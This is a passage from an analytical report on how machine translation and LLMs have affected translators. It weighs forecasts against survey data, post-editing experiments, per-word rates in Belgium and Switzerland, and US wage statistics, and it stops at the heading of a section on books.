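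TAUS's 2012 forecast holds up better if judged only at its 2020 deadline. The US count of translators and interpreters rose by 28% between 2012 and 2020, which could reasonably count as "many more people". But TAUS was probably wrong that free MT would create the jobs, because the number of translators grew more slowly where people used Google Translate more. The count has fallen by 9% since 2020, so "plenty of work for everyone" describes the years since then poorly.

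Translated's forecast can't be judged yet, because the company tied it to a level of quality that it expected in 2027 or 2028. The market would have to change abruptly for the forecast to come true soon after that. The industry's revenue rose by about 12% between 2022 and 2025. If spending on professional translation had grown at the same rate while requests doubled, the average price of a request would have fallen by about 44%. A tenfold increase in requests would have meant a fall of almost 90%, which few translators would welcome even with the extra work.

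## The forecast that translators would become editors of machine output

The optimists expected much of translators' extra work to be checking machine output. Other forecasters thought such checking would become translators' main work whether or not the volume of work grew. These forecasters were largely right that most professional translation would pass through MT, which had happened by about 2025. There is much less evidence that correcting MT will give translators a lasting occupation.

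### How a post-editing job works

Suppose a German manufacturer needs a 10,000-word washing-machine manual in English and sends the file to a language company. A project manager loads it into translation software, which separates the text from the layout and splits it into segments, usually one sentence each. The translation memory supplies old translations for sentences that match earlier work, say 4,000 words. A machine translation system drafts the other 6,000, and the project manager sends a freelancer the full text, along with a glossary, instructions and a deadline.

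The freelancer reads each segment of the German beside the draft, then accepts the draft, corrects it, or deletes it and translates the segment themselves. Afterwards they read the English through, run an automatic check for slips such as missing numbers, and return the file. A second person may review it before the company restores the layout. The company usually adds the corrected sentences to its translation memory and may also use them to train its MT system, which helps reduce the need for post-editing.

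Clients can order light or full post-editing. Light post-editing aims for a text that readers can understand and that doesn't mislead them, even if it sounds clumsy, while full post-editing aims for the quality of a human translation. If the draft reads "Before the cleaning it is necessary to switch the machine off", a light post-editor leaves it alone and a full post-editor changes it to "Switch off the machine before cleaning it". If the draft tells people to switch the machine on, both have to correct it, and both need to read the German original to notice the error. Light post-editing therefore saves more typing than reading. It probably saves less work than it used to, because recent systems produce few clumsy sentences in the major languages, and a light post-editor still has to find the errors of meaning.

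### Who forecast it, and when

In 2010, the translation scholar Ignacio Garcia tested a new Google tool that filled empty segments with machine translation by default. Trainee translators worked from English into Chinese, with and without the machine drafts. The drafts did not significantly change their speed, but independent markers preferred the post-edited version in 33 of 56 cases. That is only five more than an even split, though many professionals at the time assumed post-editing would make translations worse.

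Anthony Pym, another translation scholar, made a broader forecast in 2013. He expected translation memory combined with statistical MT to replace fully human translation in many fields, and translators to move into correcting the language of the output. Subject experts with no translation training would do more of the work. In the washing-machine example, an engineer might correct the technical content and a translator would tidy the English. The translator would need less specialist knowledge than before, and perhaps less German.

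By 2015, Garcia was reporting a stronger view among technology optimists, who expected post-editing to be "the answer in most situations" by the end of the decade and to make existing translation software redundant (quoted in Alonso and Vieira, *The Translator's Amanuensis 2020*, 2017). Garcia didn't endorse this view, and called attempts to picture the technology of 2020 "guesswork at best". Alonso and Vieira imagined a tool that would track translators' eyes for signs of difficulty and estimate in advance how much work a draft needed. They described the year in their title as largely symbolic.

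Forecasts became easier to check once neural MT was in use. In the ELIS (2022) survey, university staff who train translators expected most professional translation to be based on MT by 2030. In ELIS Research's *European Language Industry Survey 2023* (2023), 55% of academics expected this by 2030 at the latest, and 17% thought it would never happen. The same edition listed post-editing among the most promising areas for growth. ELIS Research's *European Language Industry Survey 2024* (2024) made the bolder prediction that translators would use MT or other AI in more than half of professional translation by 2025.

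### More than half of professional work

Adoption rates overstate how much language companies and freelancers use MT. In the 2022 ELIS, 58% of language companies had adopted MT, but they used it in only 22% of their projects. Slator's *European Translation Survey 2022* reported that just over 70% of freelancers used MT, half of them only occasionally. The table shows the share of work that involved MT.

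| ELIS edition | Language companies | Freelancers |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 22% | 23% |
| 2023 | over 30% (industry as a whole) | – |
| 2024 | 40% | 55% |
| 2025 | 50% | 54% |

The prediction for 2025 was correct, and the academics' prediction of "by 2030" came true five years before its deadline. The optimists Garcia described in 2015 were about five years too early, since MT was still used in less than a quarter of the work in the 2022 survey. They were also wrong about existing software, because in 2024 language companies still used translators' traditional tools more than any other technology and added MT to them.

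Academics overestimated how much professionals already used MT. In 2022 they put it at 55% of professionals' work, more than twice the share professionals reported. The forecast that professionals would use MT for most of their work by 2030 was therefore less bold than it looks, because many of the people making it believed that professionals already did.

Using MT is also different from post-editing. Freelancers in the 2025 survey used MT in 54% of their work, but clients had machine-translated the text beforehand in only 24% of their projects. In most of the other work where they used MT, translators presumably chose it themselves. The work may be much the same in both cases, but a translator who chooses MT can ignore a bad draft, and the client has ordered a translation rather than post-editing.

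Other surveys also suggest that post-editing is a minority of freelancers' work. Bowker and Rodrigues (2026), in *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI*, cite a British survey from 2025 in which post-editing averaged 23.5% of translators' work. It was less than 25% of the work for almost two-thirds of respondents and more than half for nearly a fifth. In a French survey from 2022, 57% of respondents refused post-editing, and it made up about 20% of business for those who accepted it. If both groups had similar amounts of work, post-editing was less than a tenth of the total.

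When Bowker and Rodrigues surveyed members of Quebec's professional association in late 2025, more translators agreed than disagreed that their work was shifting from translation to post-editing. So the forecast was right that work would move toward post-editing, but the typical European freelancer had not become a full-time post-editor by 2025.

### How much time post-editing saves

In most experiments, translators correct a machine's draft faster than they translate from scratch. *Time Is Effort* (2025), a study of grammar-correction tools, cites three studies from 2009 to 2013 as evidence of gains in both speed and quality. In one, the software company Autodesk had 12 translators spend two days translating its documentation from English into four European languages. They completed 74% more words per hour when correcting statistical MT. All 12 were faster, but by very different amounts.

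Machine translation saved translators less time on fiction. In 2018, Antonio Toral and colleagues had six professionals translate part of a fantasy novel from English into Catalan. They worked 18% faster with statistical MT and 36% faster with neural MT.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) reports the most detailed experiment with LLMs. Merali recruited 300 translators through the online marketplaces Freelancer and Fiverr to translate from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. All had at least a year's professional experience. They first translated one text without help, then five more either unaided or with one of 13 LLMs, assigned at random. The texts were passages of roughly 75 to 115 words from business, academic and literary writing. Three experienced translators graded each translation out of seven, and participants earned a $2 bonus for each one that scored six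 or more.

The translators took 10 minutes per text without AI and 6.9 minutes with it, or 31% less time. Their speed rose 45%, from about 530 to 770 words per hour. The average grade rose from 4.5 to 4.7, which could have been due to chance.

Merali also compared the models by training compute, the amount of calculation used to build them. Translators using a model built with ten times as much compute finished 12.3% sooner, and their grades were a quarter of a point higher. This pattern held at least over the range of compute Merali tested, which was a little more than a hundredfold.

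| Experiment | Text | Machine help | Extra words per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autodesk, 2010 | Software documentation | Statistical MT | 74% |
| Toral and colleagues, 2018 | Fantasy novel | Statistical MT | 18% |
| Toral and colleagues, 2018 | Fantasy novel | Neural MT | 36% |
| Merali, 2024 | Short mixed passages | LLMs | 45% |

The 31% saving is uncertain because the unaided group completed only 108 of the 1,500 texts, which implies about 22 people. The statistical margin runs from about 14% to 48%. The comparison between models is more reliable because it uses the other 1,392 texts. Merali's translators could also decide how to use the model, whereas a post-editor receives a finished draft.

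Slower translators benefited more from better models. Merali split participants into a slower and a faster half by how long they took on the first text. Each tenfold increase in compute cut the slower half's time by 21.1%. The faster half's time fell by 4.9%, which is too little to distinguish from no effect. Merali calls the slower translators "low-skill", but some of them may just have been careful. If the pattern holds in ordinary work, language companies will have less reason to seek out fast translators, because the software narrows the gap in speed.

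### Why the savings vary

Post-editing saves time only if reading and correcting a draft takes less time than writing a translation. In the hypothetical cases below, a sentence takes 60 seconds to translate from scratch and each correction takes 30 seconds.

| | Routine text, good MT | Routine text, weak MT | Text for publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a sentence | 20 seconds | 20 seconds | 40 seconds |
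| Sentences that need correcting | 3 in 10 | 9 in 10 | 7 in 10 |
| Average correction time per sentence | 9 seconds | 27 seconds | 21 seconds |
| Total per sentence | 29 seconds | 47 seconds | 61 seconds |

Post-editing good MT takes about half as long as translating from scratch. If the MT is weak, as in a language with little training data, post-editing saves only about a fifth of the time. When the translation is for publication, the post-editor checks each sentence more carefully and corrects more of them, so even good MT saves no time.

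The type of text can matter more than the technology. Autodesk's translators gained more from statistical MT in 2010 than Toral's did from neural MT eight years later. Software manuals repeat the same terms and sentence patterns, and Autodesk had trained its system on its own earlier translations. Novelists try to avoid such repetition, and a translator may reject an accurate draft because it has the wrong voice. Some clients also object to "post-editese", unnatural phrasing that can survive correction and that translators can remove only by rewriting sentences that contain no error. *Do LLMs Truly Benefit from Longer Context in Automatic Post-Editing?* (2026) lists it among the persistent concerns about post-editing.

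Software that points out likely errors hasn't reliably made the work faster. *QE4PE* (2025) tested this with 42 professionals who corrected biomedical and social media texts translated from English into Italian and Dutch. Highlighting suspect words did not by itself predict how long editing took, but the language and type of text had an important effect. On the biomedical texts, two-thirds of those who worked with highlights were slower than without them, some taking twice as long. A highlight on a correct word slows the translator, who has to work out that nothing is wrong. The effort-predicting tool that Alonso and Vieira imagined for 2020 would have had to overcome the same problem.

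### What the work is like

Some translators find thorough post-editing harder than translating. Mark Rawson, who works between English and Chinese in Taiwan, told the Financial Times that it was "two or three times harder than pure translation work", because he has to examine the source and the draft at the same time. Merali's results don't contradict this. The average grade with AI was 4.7, well below the six that earned a bonus, so the experiment mostly measured how fast people reach an acceptable standard, while Rawson was describing the work of making sure that nothing is wrong.

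The work can also be faster yet more tiring. Researchers distinguish the technical effort of typing corrections from the cognitive effort of deciding what to correct, and Alonso and Vieira cite evidence that the number of edits is a poor guide to cognitive effort. A translator might think for a minute about whether a legal term is right and then change one word, or nothing. MT removes most of the typing but leaves many of these decisions, so translators make more of them per hour.

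In *Love's labour's found?*, Penet, Walker and Lambert (2026) analyzed an October 2023 survey of 216 freelance translators in the UK. They classified 58 of the 65 written comments about the intensity of the work as negative, and many of these described rising expectations from clients. One respondent complained that agencies paid specialists "only to clean up messes after a machine has done its job".

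Comments about using skills and having a say over the work were more evenly divided, with 86 negative and 78 positive. Translators still valued the variety and creativity of their work. But when asked how working conditions would change, they made 18 comments on this subject, all negative, and most expressed fear that post-editing would take over. Even so, a majority of respondents described their work as fulfilling.

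These figures count comments, and people with a grievance may write more of them. The survey also didn't compare post-editors with other translators. The British survey that Bowker and Rodrigues cite comes closer to that comparison. It found that translators who did more post-editing thought their pay less fair, felt less suited to their job and were less engaged with the companies that gave them work. Post-editing may have caused this, or translators who were already struggling may have accepted more post-editing work.

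According to the Financial Times, many experienced translators refuse post-editing, and people with less skill and experience take their place. Pym had predicted that the work would require less specialist knowledge. Yet the translators in Quebec who were trying to sustain their careers most often did so by specializing and getting further training, which suggests that they see little future in general post-editing.

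### Translators who choose to use MT

Many translators who dislike post-editing use machine translation willingly. In ELIS Research's 2025 survey, 69% of freelancers used it on their own initiative, up from 58% a year earlier. The share who did so in at least half of their projects rose from 16% to 29%. The Brussels Times' *More than a third of translators see their turnover decline* reports that 85% of 114 members of a Belgian translators' association used AI themselves, but only about half accepted requests to proofread machine translations.

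A translator who is free to choose might use MT for a repetitive list of spare parts, ignore it for the introduction, and ask an LLM for five ways to phrase a slogan. When a client imposes a machine draft, the translator has to work through all of it, usually at a lower rate. This may be why French translators in a 2026 survey cited by Bowker and Rodrigues found post-editing less attractive, especially when clients imposed it and paid less.

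Among Quebec translators asked about the use of AI in their profession, 44% had mixed feelings, over a quarter were positive and just over a fifth were negative. Most respondents were experienced and worked between English and French, a pair that AI handles well, so they had seen both how useful it could be and how much work it could take from them.

### When companies drop the human step

Post-editing exists only while MT is good enough to be worth correcting but still needs correction. Anyone who forecast both rapid progress in MT and a stable career in post-editing had to explain why MT would stop improving while it still needed correction. For some texts, it has improved past that point. The Financial Times reports that more companies are starting to skip post-editing because they are satisfied with the machine's version, though it gives no figures.

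The ELIS surveys contain weak evidence of this. Between the 2024 and 2025 editions, language companies' use of MT rose from 40% to 50% of projects, but the share of freelancers' projects that arrived already machine-translated stayed at 24%. Some of the additional machine translations may have gone to clients without a freelancer checking them. However, staff could have checked them instead, and the surveyed companies and freelancers don't necessarily work with each other.

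RWS's *Five ways AI reshaped the translation industry in 2025* suggests the opposite, reporting that 90–98% of respondents who used MT or LLMs did some level of post-editing. But RWS, a language company, sells human review, and "some level" would include a business that checks its contracts and publishes everything else unedited. The figure shows that few companies have stopped human checking completely, but not how much text they still check. ATC (2026), the British trade association for language companies, similarly found that almost all of them now use AI, but to widely varying extents.

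Software may also take over the correcting. In automatic post-editing, one system translates and another, now often an LLM, revises the result. A company that trusted such a system could keep an editing step without paying a human editor. *Do LLMs Truly Benefit from Longer Context in Automatic Post-Editing?* examines whether LLMs revise better when they can read the whole document, as a human editor would.

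Companies that still want people to check translations will need a supply of skilled translators, because a person who can't translate well is unlikely to notice the errors in a fluent draft. Trainees used to learn on simple, general texts, which clients increasingly leave to AI. Bowker and Rodrigues asked translators in Quebec how AI had affected their willingness to supervise student placements. Of the 48 who were in a position to supervise, 13 were no longer willing and another 10 were less willing than before.

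## What happened to rates and earnings

Most forecasts about translators' pay were warnings without numbers. In 2023, the OECD reported concerns about post-editing and pay but gave no figure. According to Slator, 77% of freelancers in the 2022 European Language Industry Survey (ELIS) worried about pressure on prices, but that result doesn't show how far they feared prices would fall. In 2020, BLS projections showed how many translator jobs to expect in 2030, but BLS does not project pay.

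Optimists were more specific, at least about the mechanism. They expected translators to work so much faster with AI that they could accept lower rates and still earn at least as much as before. People were still making this argument in November 2026. *AIを使って安く大量に訳す。それが翻訳者の生き残る道なのでしょうか？* (2026), a post on the Japanese freelancer's blog 翻訳個人事業主の仕事, cites someone who attended the Japan Translation Federation's festival and reported hearing that the translators who survive will be those who use AI to handle large volumes at low rates. The blogger wasn't there and didn't know the exact words, but remembered hearing much the same at the festival a few years earlier.

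### Can speed make up for a lower rate?

A translator's hourly pay is the rate per word multiplied by the number of words translated in an hour. To earn the same per hour after a rate cut, the translator has to work 1 ÷ (1 − the cut) times as fast. The speed needed rises steeply as cuts get deeper, from 1.25 times the original speed for a 20% cut to twice for a 50% cut and five times for an 80% cut.

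Translators have reported cuts of very different sizes. *Lost in compensation* (Girletti and Lefer, 2025) found that agencies in Belgium paid about 40% less per word for post-editing than for translation. *Work Prospects for Linguists* (Hebblethwaite, 2026) quotes a member of Britain's Chartered Institute of Linguists whose main agency had halved its post-editing rates a year earlier and was now asking for a further cut. In China, *AI翻译冲击下，翻译行业从业者面临生存困境与转型抉择* (虎嗅网, 2026), based on interviews with four translators, reports that rates fell from 350–500 yuan per thousand characters to 150–200 yuan or less. In subtitling, one reported cut was from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video.

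| Change in rate | Cut | Speed needed to keep hourly pay |
|---|---|---|
| From translation to post-editing, Belgian agencies | 40% | 1.7 times |
| Post-editing for one CIOL member | 50% | 2 times |
| Written translation in China | 57–60% | 2.3–2.5 times |
| Subtitling, $5 to $1.50 a minute | 70% | 3.3 times |

The Chinese figures probably exaggerate the fall, because the older rate was for high-end work in 2017 and the newer one is for translation in general. The CIOL member's loss may be larger than it looks. If the agency's post-editing rate started 40% below its translation rate, as in Belgium, halving it would have left 30% of the translation rate. The member would then need to work 3.3 times as fast as when translating from scratch to earn as much per hour.

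In the experiments on post-editing, translators worked 1.2 to 1.7 times as fast with machine help. The largest gain, on repetitive software manuals, would offset a rate cut of about 43%. The 45% gain in Merali's experiment with LLMs would offset a cut of 31%, which is smaller than any of the cuts in the table.

Translators may have become faster since those experiments. Translated's average of 2 seconds per word at the end of 2022 is 1,800 words an hour, more than three times the unaided speed in Merali's study. At that pace, even a 70% cut in the per-word rate would leave hourly pay about the same. But Translated left out the slowest sentences and measured only the time translators spent on individual sentences. A real job also includes reading through the whole text at the end and asking the client about abbreviations.

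Merali's experiment paid translators a fixed amount for each text, so they kept the benefit of working faster. They earned 16.1% more per minute for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model. In the market, clients and agencies know that the software saves time, and they can ask for a discount. Translators lost the savings from translation memory this way in the 1990s.

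A freelancer also needs enough work to fill those hours. 翻訳個人事業主の仕事 gives the example of a translator who goes from 2,500 words a day to 5,000 with AI and accepts a 30% lower rate. Daily income rises by 40%, but only if there are 5,000 words to translate every day. The translator needs about 3,570 words a day to match the old income. At 3,000 words a day, income falls by 16% and the translator has no work for two-fifths of the day.

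The blogger's main objection is that everyone else can use the same software. A translator who doubles their speed can take work from competitors who haven't sped up. If all translators double their speed and accept 30% less per word, clients have to buy 43% more words to keep the translators' combined income the same, and twice as many to keep them all as busy as before. There is little evidence that demand for human translation has grown that much. Agencies and their clients have the software too, and some of them will stop buying human translation altogether.

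### What agencies pay for post-editing

Some of the most detailed recent figures on freelancers' rates come from Belgium, where Girletti and Lefer surveyed 176 freelancers between June and August 2024. They asked each freelancer about the rates paid by up to three agencies and three direct clients. The table shows what agencies paid per word of the original text. In the table, "revision" means checking another person's translation.

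| Service | Mean rate | Median rate | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | €0.10 | €0.09 | 90 |
| Post-editing | €0.06 | €0.05 | 40 |
| Revision | €0.03 | €0.03 | 31 |

At Merali's speeds, a translator working from scratch at the mean rate would earn €53 an hour (530 words at €0.10), and a post-editor would earn €46 (770 words at €0.06), or 13% less. In practice, post-editing could pay more or less than translating from scratch, because Merali's texts were short passages and the time saved varies widely with the text. The rates exclude discounts for sentences that resemble earlier translations, which agencies applied in 81% of the cases where they paid for post-editing by the word.

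The survey found less dramatic changes in translation rates themselves. Girletti and Lefer compare their results with a 2018 survey by the Belgian translators' association and find that agencies still paid around €0.10 a word for translation and €0.03 for revision. Direct clients, who usually pay more, had gone from paying €0.13 to €0.12 a word for translation. Because these figures are rounded, the fall could be between almost nothing and about 15%. The two surveys also had different respondents.

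Inflation reduced translators' real pay more than any cut in the nominal rate did. Belgian consumer prices rose by roughly 23% between 2018 and 2024, so a translator whose rate stayed at €0.10 could buy about 19% less with it.

Average pay per word can also fall while the price list stays the same. Suppose an agency used to send a freelancer 10,000 words to translate at €0.10 and now sends a quarter of them for post-editing at €0.06. The freelancer's income from the same number of words falls from €1,000 to €900, but a survey of translation rates would record no change. A quarter is a realistic share. *Survey on rates, pricing methods, and income satisfaction* (Girletti and Lefer, 2025), a separate report on Belgium, found that post-editing made up 27% of the workload on average for those who did it.

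Post-editing rates may fall further. Agencies in Belgium pay €0.06 for correcting a machine's translation and €0.03 for revising a person's, presumably because they expect the machine's to need more work. That reason weakens as machine output approaches human quality. If agencies came to treat the two as the same job, the post-editing rate would fall to €0.03.

Swiss freelancers have some protection against this because many charge by the hour. Girletti and Lefer also surveyed 194 of them between October 2024 and January 2025. The freelancers charged direct clients about 90 Swiss francs an hour for both post-editing and revision. An hourly rate doesn't reward translators for working faster, but the client pays for the extra time if the machine's draft is bad.

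Of the 81 Belgian freelancers who gave a view, 59 also preferred to charge by the hour for post-editing, but agencies paid by the word in 63 of the 79 cases the freelancers reported. Only 21% were satisfied with what they earned from post-editing for agencies, the lowest satisfaction rate in the Belgian survey. Freelancers in both countries were otherwise fairly content with how clients calculated their pay but objected to the amount.

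### Freelancers' own forecasts

ELIS allows a simple test of forecasting because people in the industry report what they expect in each edition and what happened in the next. A group of industry associations and the European Commission help run it. The 2025 edition had 1,322 participants, including students and university staff. About 40% of the freelancers were from France, Italy and Hungary, and very few participants were under 30.

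ELIS Research says it can't guarantee that the results represent the global industry. Large companies, which seem to have suffered less, are underrepresented.

ELIS reports many results as a score from −2 (strong decrease) to +2 (strong increase). The following hypothetical group of 100 freelancers would score −0.31.

| Change in activity | Points each | Freelancers | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|
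| Strong decrease | −2 | 10 | −20 |
| Decrease | −1 | 35 | −35 |
| No change | 0 | 34 | 0 |
| Increase | +1 | 18 | +18 |
| Strong increase | +2 | 3 | +6 |
| All | | 100 | −31 |

In this group, 45 reported a decrease in activity and 21 an increase, a net −24%. The score is lower, at −31%, because it counts a strong decrease double. It doesn't mean that activity fell by 31%.

In the 2024 edition, a net 12% of freelancers expected their activity to grow that year. The score for what actually happened was −0.31. The two figures are in different units, so one can't be subtracted from the other, but freelancers clearly got the direction wrong.

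Language companies made the same mistake. According to ELIS Research, a net 31% of them expected growth in 2024. Afterwards, 18% reported higher revenue and 50% reported lower revenue, a net −32%. Revenue rose by an average of 16% in the first group and fell by an average of 19% in the second. If revenue at the other companies didn't change, the average company's revenue fell by about 7% (0.18 × 16 − 0.50 × 19 = −6.6).

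These forecasters were predicting their own business less than a year ahead, knowing what orders they had, and were still too optimistic. ELIS Research says they had been disappointed the previous year too, so this wasn't a single unlucky forecast. Their errors are a reason to doubt anyone who claims to know what translators will earn in ten years.

Freelancers lowered their expectations for 2025, with a net 2% expecting growth, while companies expected a slight decline. Freelancers also expected prices to keep falling. Together, these answers amount to a weak version of the optimists' argument, in which a little more work makes up for lower rates.

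The next edition, which covers 2025, was due to be presented on March 17, 2026 (European Commission, *European Language Industry Survey (ELIS) 2026 Results*, 2026). In *The Landscape for Linguists in 2026*, Aboelezz, Hebblethwaite and Worne (2026) quote its report on "widespread concerns" and an uneven transition, but give no score for freelancers' activity. Bowker and Rodrigues cite the same edition among surveys in which European translators noticed a drop in work. Even the modest forecast for 2025 was therefore probably too high, though these accounts don't show by how much.

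### Falling prices and stable margins

ELIS participants said prices began falling in 2023 and that the fall became more visible in 2024. Companies expected both their own prices and the rates they paid freelancers to be fairly stable in 2025, while freelancers expected further cuts. ELIS Research suggests that both could be right, because freelancers have the most trouble negotiating with large companies, few of which answer the survey.

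Companies also said that they had become less profitable, but their gross margin on translation stayed at 38%. Gross margin is the share of the price left after the direct costs of a job, which are mostly the freelancer's fee when a company outsources translation. If a client pays €100 and the margin is 38%, direct costs are €62. If the price falls to €90 and the margin stays the same, direct costs must fall to about €56. The company has then passed on the full 10% cut, either by paying the freelancer a lower rate or by buying less of their time.

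Girletti and Lefer cite a 2024 European Language Council survey with more favorable results. Of its 600 respondents, 83% of them freelancers, about 70% said their rates had risen or stayed the same, and only 35.5% reported a smaller workload. This doesn't necessarily contradict ELIS. If 15% of respondents had higher rates, 55% the same and 30% lower, then 70% would have avoided a cut, but the net figure, the share with increases minus the share with cuts, would be −15%. After the inflation of 2022 and 2023, most of those with unchanged rates were also worse off.

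### What translators report about income and leaving

The Society of Authors, a British trade union for writers, illustrators and translators, surveyed its members in January 2024 and received 787 responses. More than a third of the translators said they had lost work because of generative AI, and 43% said it had reduced their income. Only some of the respondents were translators, and many of those translators work on books, so these percentages may not apply to someone who translates contracts.

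Other surveys cover satisfaction or plans to leave, so they are hard to combine. *Report reveals translator concerns over workload, pay and career sustainability* (2026) gives results from members of ITI, a British professional body. Bowker and Rodrigues surveyed translators in Quebec, and CIOL polled its members on how they felt about 2026.

| Survey | When | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
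| Girletti and Lefer, Belgium | June–August 2024 | 176 | 49% dissatisfied with income, 38% satisfied |
| ITI | August–September 2024 | 381 | A quarter felt fairly paid |
| Girletti and Lefer, Switzerland | October 2024–January 2025 | 194 | 27% dissatisfied with income, 60% satisfied |
| ELIS | 2025 edition | 654 freelancers | 23% considering ending freelance work |
| Bowker and Rodrigues | November–December 2025 | 175 complete | 29% thinking of leaving because of AI |
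| CIOL | January 2026 | Not published | 42% pessimistic about the year |

Not everyone answered every question. The income results come from 133 of the Belgians and 153 of the Swiss, and the Quebec figure comes from 197 people, some of whom didn't finish the survey.

Swiss freelancers were much happier with their income than Belgian freelancers, although both groups have the same software. Girletti and Lefer point out that the Swiss are older and more experienced on average, and that more of them work for direct clients. In Switzerland, agencies paid 38% less per word than direct clients did. ITI likewise found that members with more direct clients felt more fairly paid. Direct clients may not account for all of the benefit, since translators who can find them might do well anyway.

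Translators can be unhappy about their pay and still like their job. In Belgium, 64% of freelancers were satisfied with their work overall, many because they enjoy translating and like their independence. This may help explain why rates can fall a long way before translators quit, since people who like their work will accept larger pay cuts than people who don't.

In ELIS, 57% of freelancers said they earned enough from freelancing, only slightly fewer than a year earlier. But fewer than half thought it was a viable long-term career. Confidence fell furthest among those with less than two years' experience, from 69% to 41% in one year.

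Translators' plans to leave the profession are not a very reliable forecast of how many will leave. The ELIS question was about "considering" leaving, which could mean anything from applying for other jobs to feeling briefly dissatisfied. In the ITI survey, 66% intended to stay for at least five years. In France, a 2022 survey that Bowker and Rodrigues cite found that 9% were considering a change of career. The later figures of 23% and 29% suggest that more translators now have doubts, but the questions and the countries differ. None of these surveys included a follow-up with the same people to find out who had left.

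CIOL's poll was presented the most optimistically. It found 42% of respondents pessimistic and nearly a third optimistic. Hebblethwaite writes that a majority were optimistic or neutral, but a majority were also pessimistic or neutral. Some members reported that work had picked up in late 2025, and a few thought clients were coming back after trying AI. Translators in Quebec gave mixed answers when asked about this, and many weren't sure.

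### Who answers these surveys

The largest gap in all of these surveys is that they leave out people who have already stopped translating. Suppose 100 translators each earn €40,000. Twenty lose most of their work and leave the profession, and the other 80 see their income fall by 10%. A survey of those who remain will show a 10% fall, but the group's total income from translation has fallen by 28%, from €4 million to €2.88 million.

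The number of freelancers answering ELIS fell 29%, from 919 in 2024 to 654 in 2025. Girletti and Lefer suspect that some of the missing freelancers had left the profession or were close to leaving, which would make the share earning enough look higher than it is. Others may just have been tired of surveys, so the 29% drop can't be read as the share of translators who quit.

Professional associations distribute most of these questionnaires, so their members are overrepresented. Members made up 70% of the freelancers in ELIS and 68% of those in the Belgian survey. Earlier surveys found that members tend to charge more than other translators or to be more satisfied, so this also makes conditions look better than they are. The respondents' high average level of experience probably has the same effect. Almost half of the Quebec respondents had been translating for more than 20 years, and graduates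 who never found a first client have no reason to be on the mailing list.

Grievances can bias a survey in the opposite direction, because a translator who has just lost an important client is more likely to spend 40 minutes on a questionnaire about AI than one who is busy. In Quebec, only 18% of the association's members started the survey, and just over a third of those finished it. Bowker and Rodrigues think freelancers may be especially motivated to respond because they are more vulnerable.

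Asking people whether they lost work "because of AI" is also a problem, because a translator usually knows that an agency has stopped calling but not why. The agency may have switched to MT, found someone cheaper or lost the client. 虎嗅网 interviewed a translator in China whose company lost about half its yearly income when the pandemic stopped international meetings, well before ChatGPT.

These surveys probably overstate how discontented working translators are and understate how much income translators as a group have lost, so their percentages shouldn't be taken as measurements of the whole profession. Still, translators reported lower rates and less work in surveys run by different people in Britain, Belgium, Switzerland and Quebec, so the decline is probably real.

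### Employees' wages

Official US figures show a much smaller decline. BLS put the median wage of interpreters and translators working as employees at $43,300 in May 2010 and $60,170 in May 2025. US consumer prices rose by about 47% in that time, so the 2010 wage was worth about $63,800 in 2025 money, and the 2025 wage was about 6% lower.

| | May 2010 | May 2025 | Change after inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
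| Interpreters and translators | $43,300 | $60,170 | −6% |
| All occupations | $33,840 | $50,980 | +2% |
| Ratio | 1.28 | 1.18 | |

Interpreters and translators still earn more than the typical American employee, but their advantage has shrunk from 28% to 18%. If they had kept the 28% advantage, their median wage in 2025 would have been about $65,200, which is $5,000 more than it was. That loss is much smaller than the loss from a halved post-editing rate. Because these figures compare only two years, far apart, they can't show when the advantage shrank or how much of the change MT caused. In the study by Llanos-Paredes and Frey, translators' wages dipped after Google Translate appeared and then recovered.

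The Financial Times, however, reports that translators now earn less than the average across the whole economy. It probably used the mean wage rather than the median. High earners such as surgeons and executives raise the mean but hardly affect the median. The mean for all US occupations was about $68,000 in May 2024. The median wage for interpreters and translators a year later was $60,170, which is still more than most American employees earn. Figures that include freelancers or part-time workers could also put translators below the average.

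The BLS wage data miss most of the decline that freelancers describe, mainly because they exclude the self-employed. Agencies can offer a freelancer a lower rate on the next job, but an employer has to renegotiate a contract to cut an employee's wage. Employers will often prefer to give smaller raises or leave a post empty when someone retires.

The data also mix translators with interpreters, whose work depends much less on the price of written translation. The median wage was $63,000 in hospitals and $61,230 in education, where much of the work is probably interpreting. If pay for translators fell while pay for interpreters rose, the combined median could stay the same. It could even rise if the worst-paid translators lost their jobs.

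Finally, the yearly wage is calculated for full-time work, so it can differ from what translators actually earn in a year. BLS's yearly figure of about $60,170 is its median hourly wage of $28.93 multiplied by 2,080 hours, or 40 hours a week for 52 weeks. BLS says part-time work is common in this occupation. If an employer cuts a translator from 40 hours a week to 20 at the same hourly wage, the translator loses half their income, but the official wage doesn't change.

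## The kinds of translation that were expected to be safe

A translator whose rates are falling can specialize, as some in Quebec have done, but this helps only if some specialisms are safer than others. Forecasters have long named roughly the same safe ones: literature, law, medicine, the documents of public institutions, and interpreting. They expected MT to replace people for routine text but not in these fields.

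In Google's *Breaking down the language barrier* (April 2012), Franz Och estimated that Google Translate handled about as much text in a day as all professional translators produced in a year. But he added that "for nuanced or mission-critical translations, nothing beats a human translator", and expected experts to become "more crucial than ever". Kurzweil had said a year earlier that even the best translators couldn't fully translate literature. Euronews (2017) reported the view that the human element in translation and interpreting "cannot be replicated by machine learning".

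People who run translation services still make this forecast. Ildikó Horváth directs the Translation Centre for the Bodies of the European Union, which translates for other EU agencies. In the foreword to the Centre's *Draft Single Programming Document 2027-2029* (2026), Horváth wrote that technology would enhance human expertise, "but it will not replace it".

The usual reasons differ from one kind of work to another.

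| Work | Reason for expecting it to be safe | What could end the protection |
|---|---|---|
| Literature | Readers care about style | Publishers settle for plainer prose at a lower cost |
| Law and medicine | Errors are expensive, and someone has to answer for them | Errors become rare, or someone else accepts the liability |
| Confidential documents | Clients can't paste secrets into a public website | Clients get a secure system of their own |
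| Public institutions | The law requires several languages | Officials decide that machine output satisfies the law |
| Interpreting | People interrupt, mumble and react to each other | Software learns to cope with live speech |

The arguments from style and live interaction are mainly about what software can't do. They fail when the software improves, which researchers can test. The arguments from liability, confidentiality and legal requirements are about what buyers are allowed or willing to do. A court can require a human interpreter for years after a machine could do the job, and a publisher can drop its translators before the machine writes well.

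### Books

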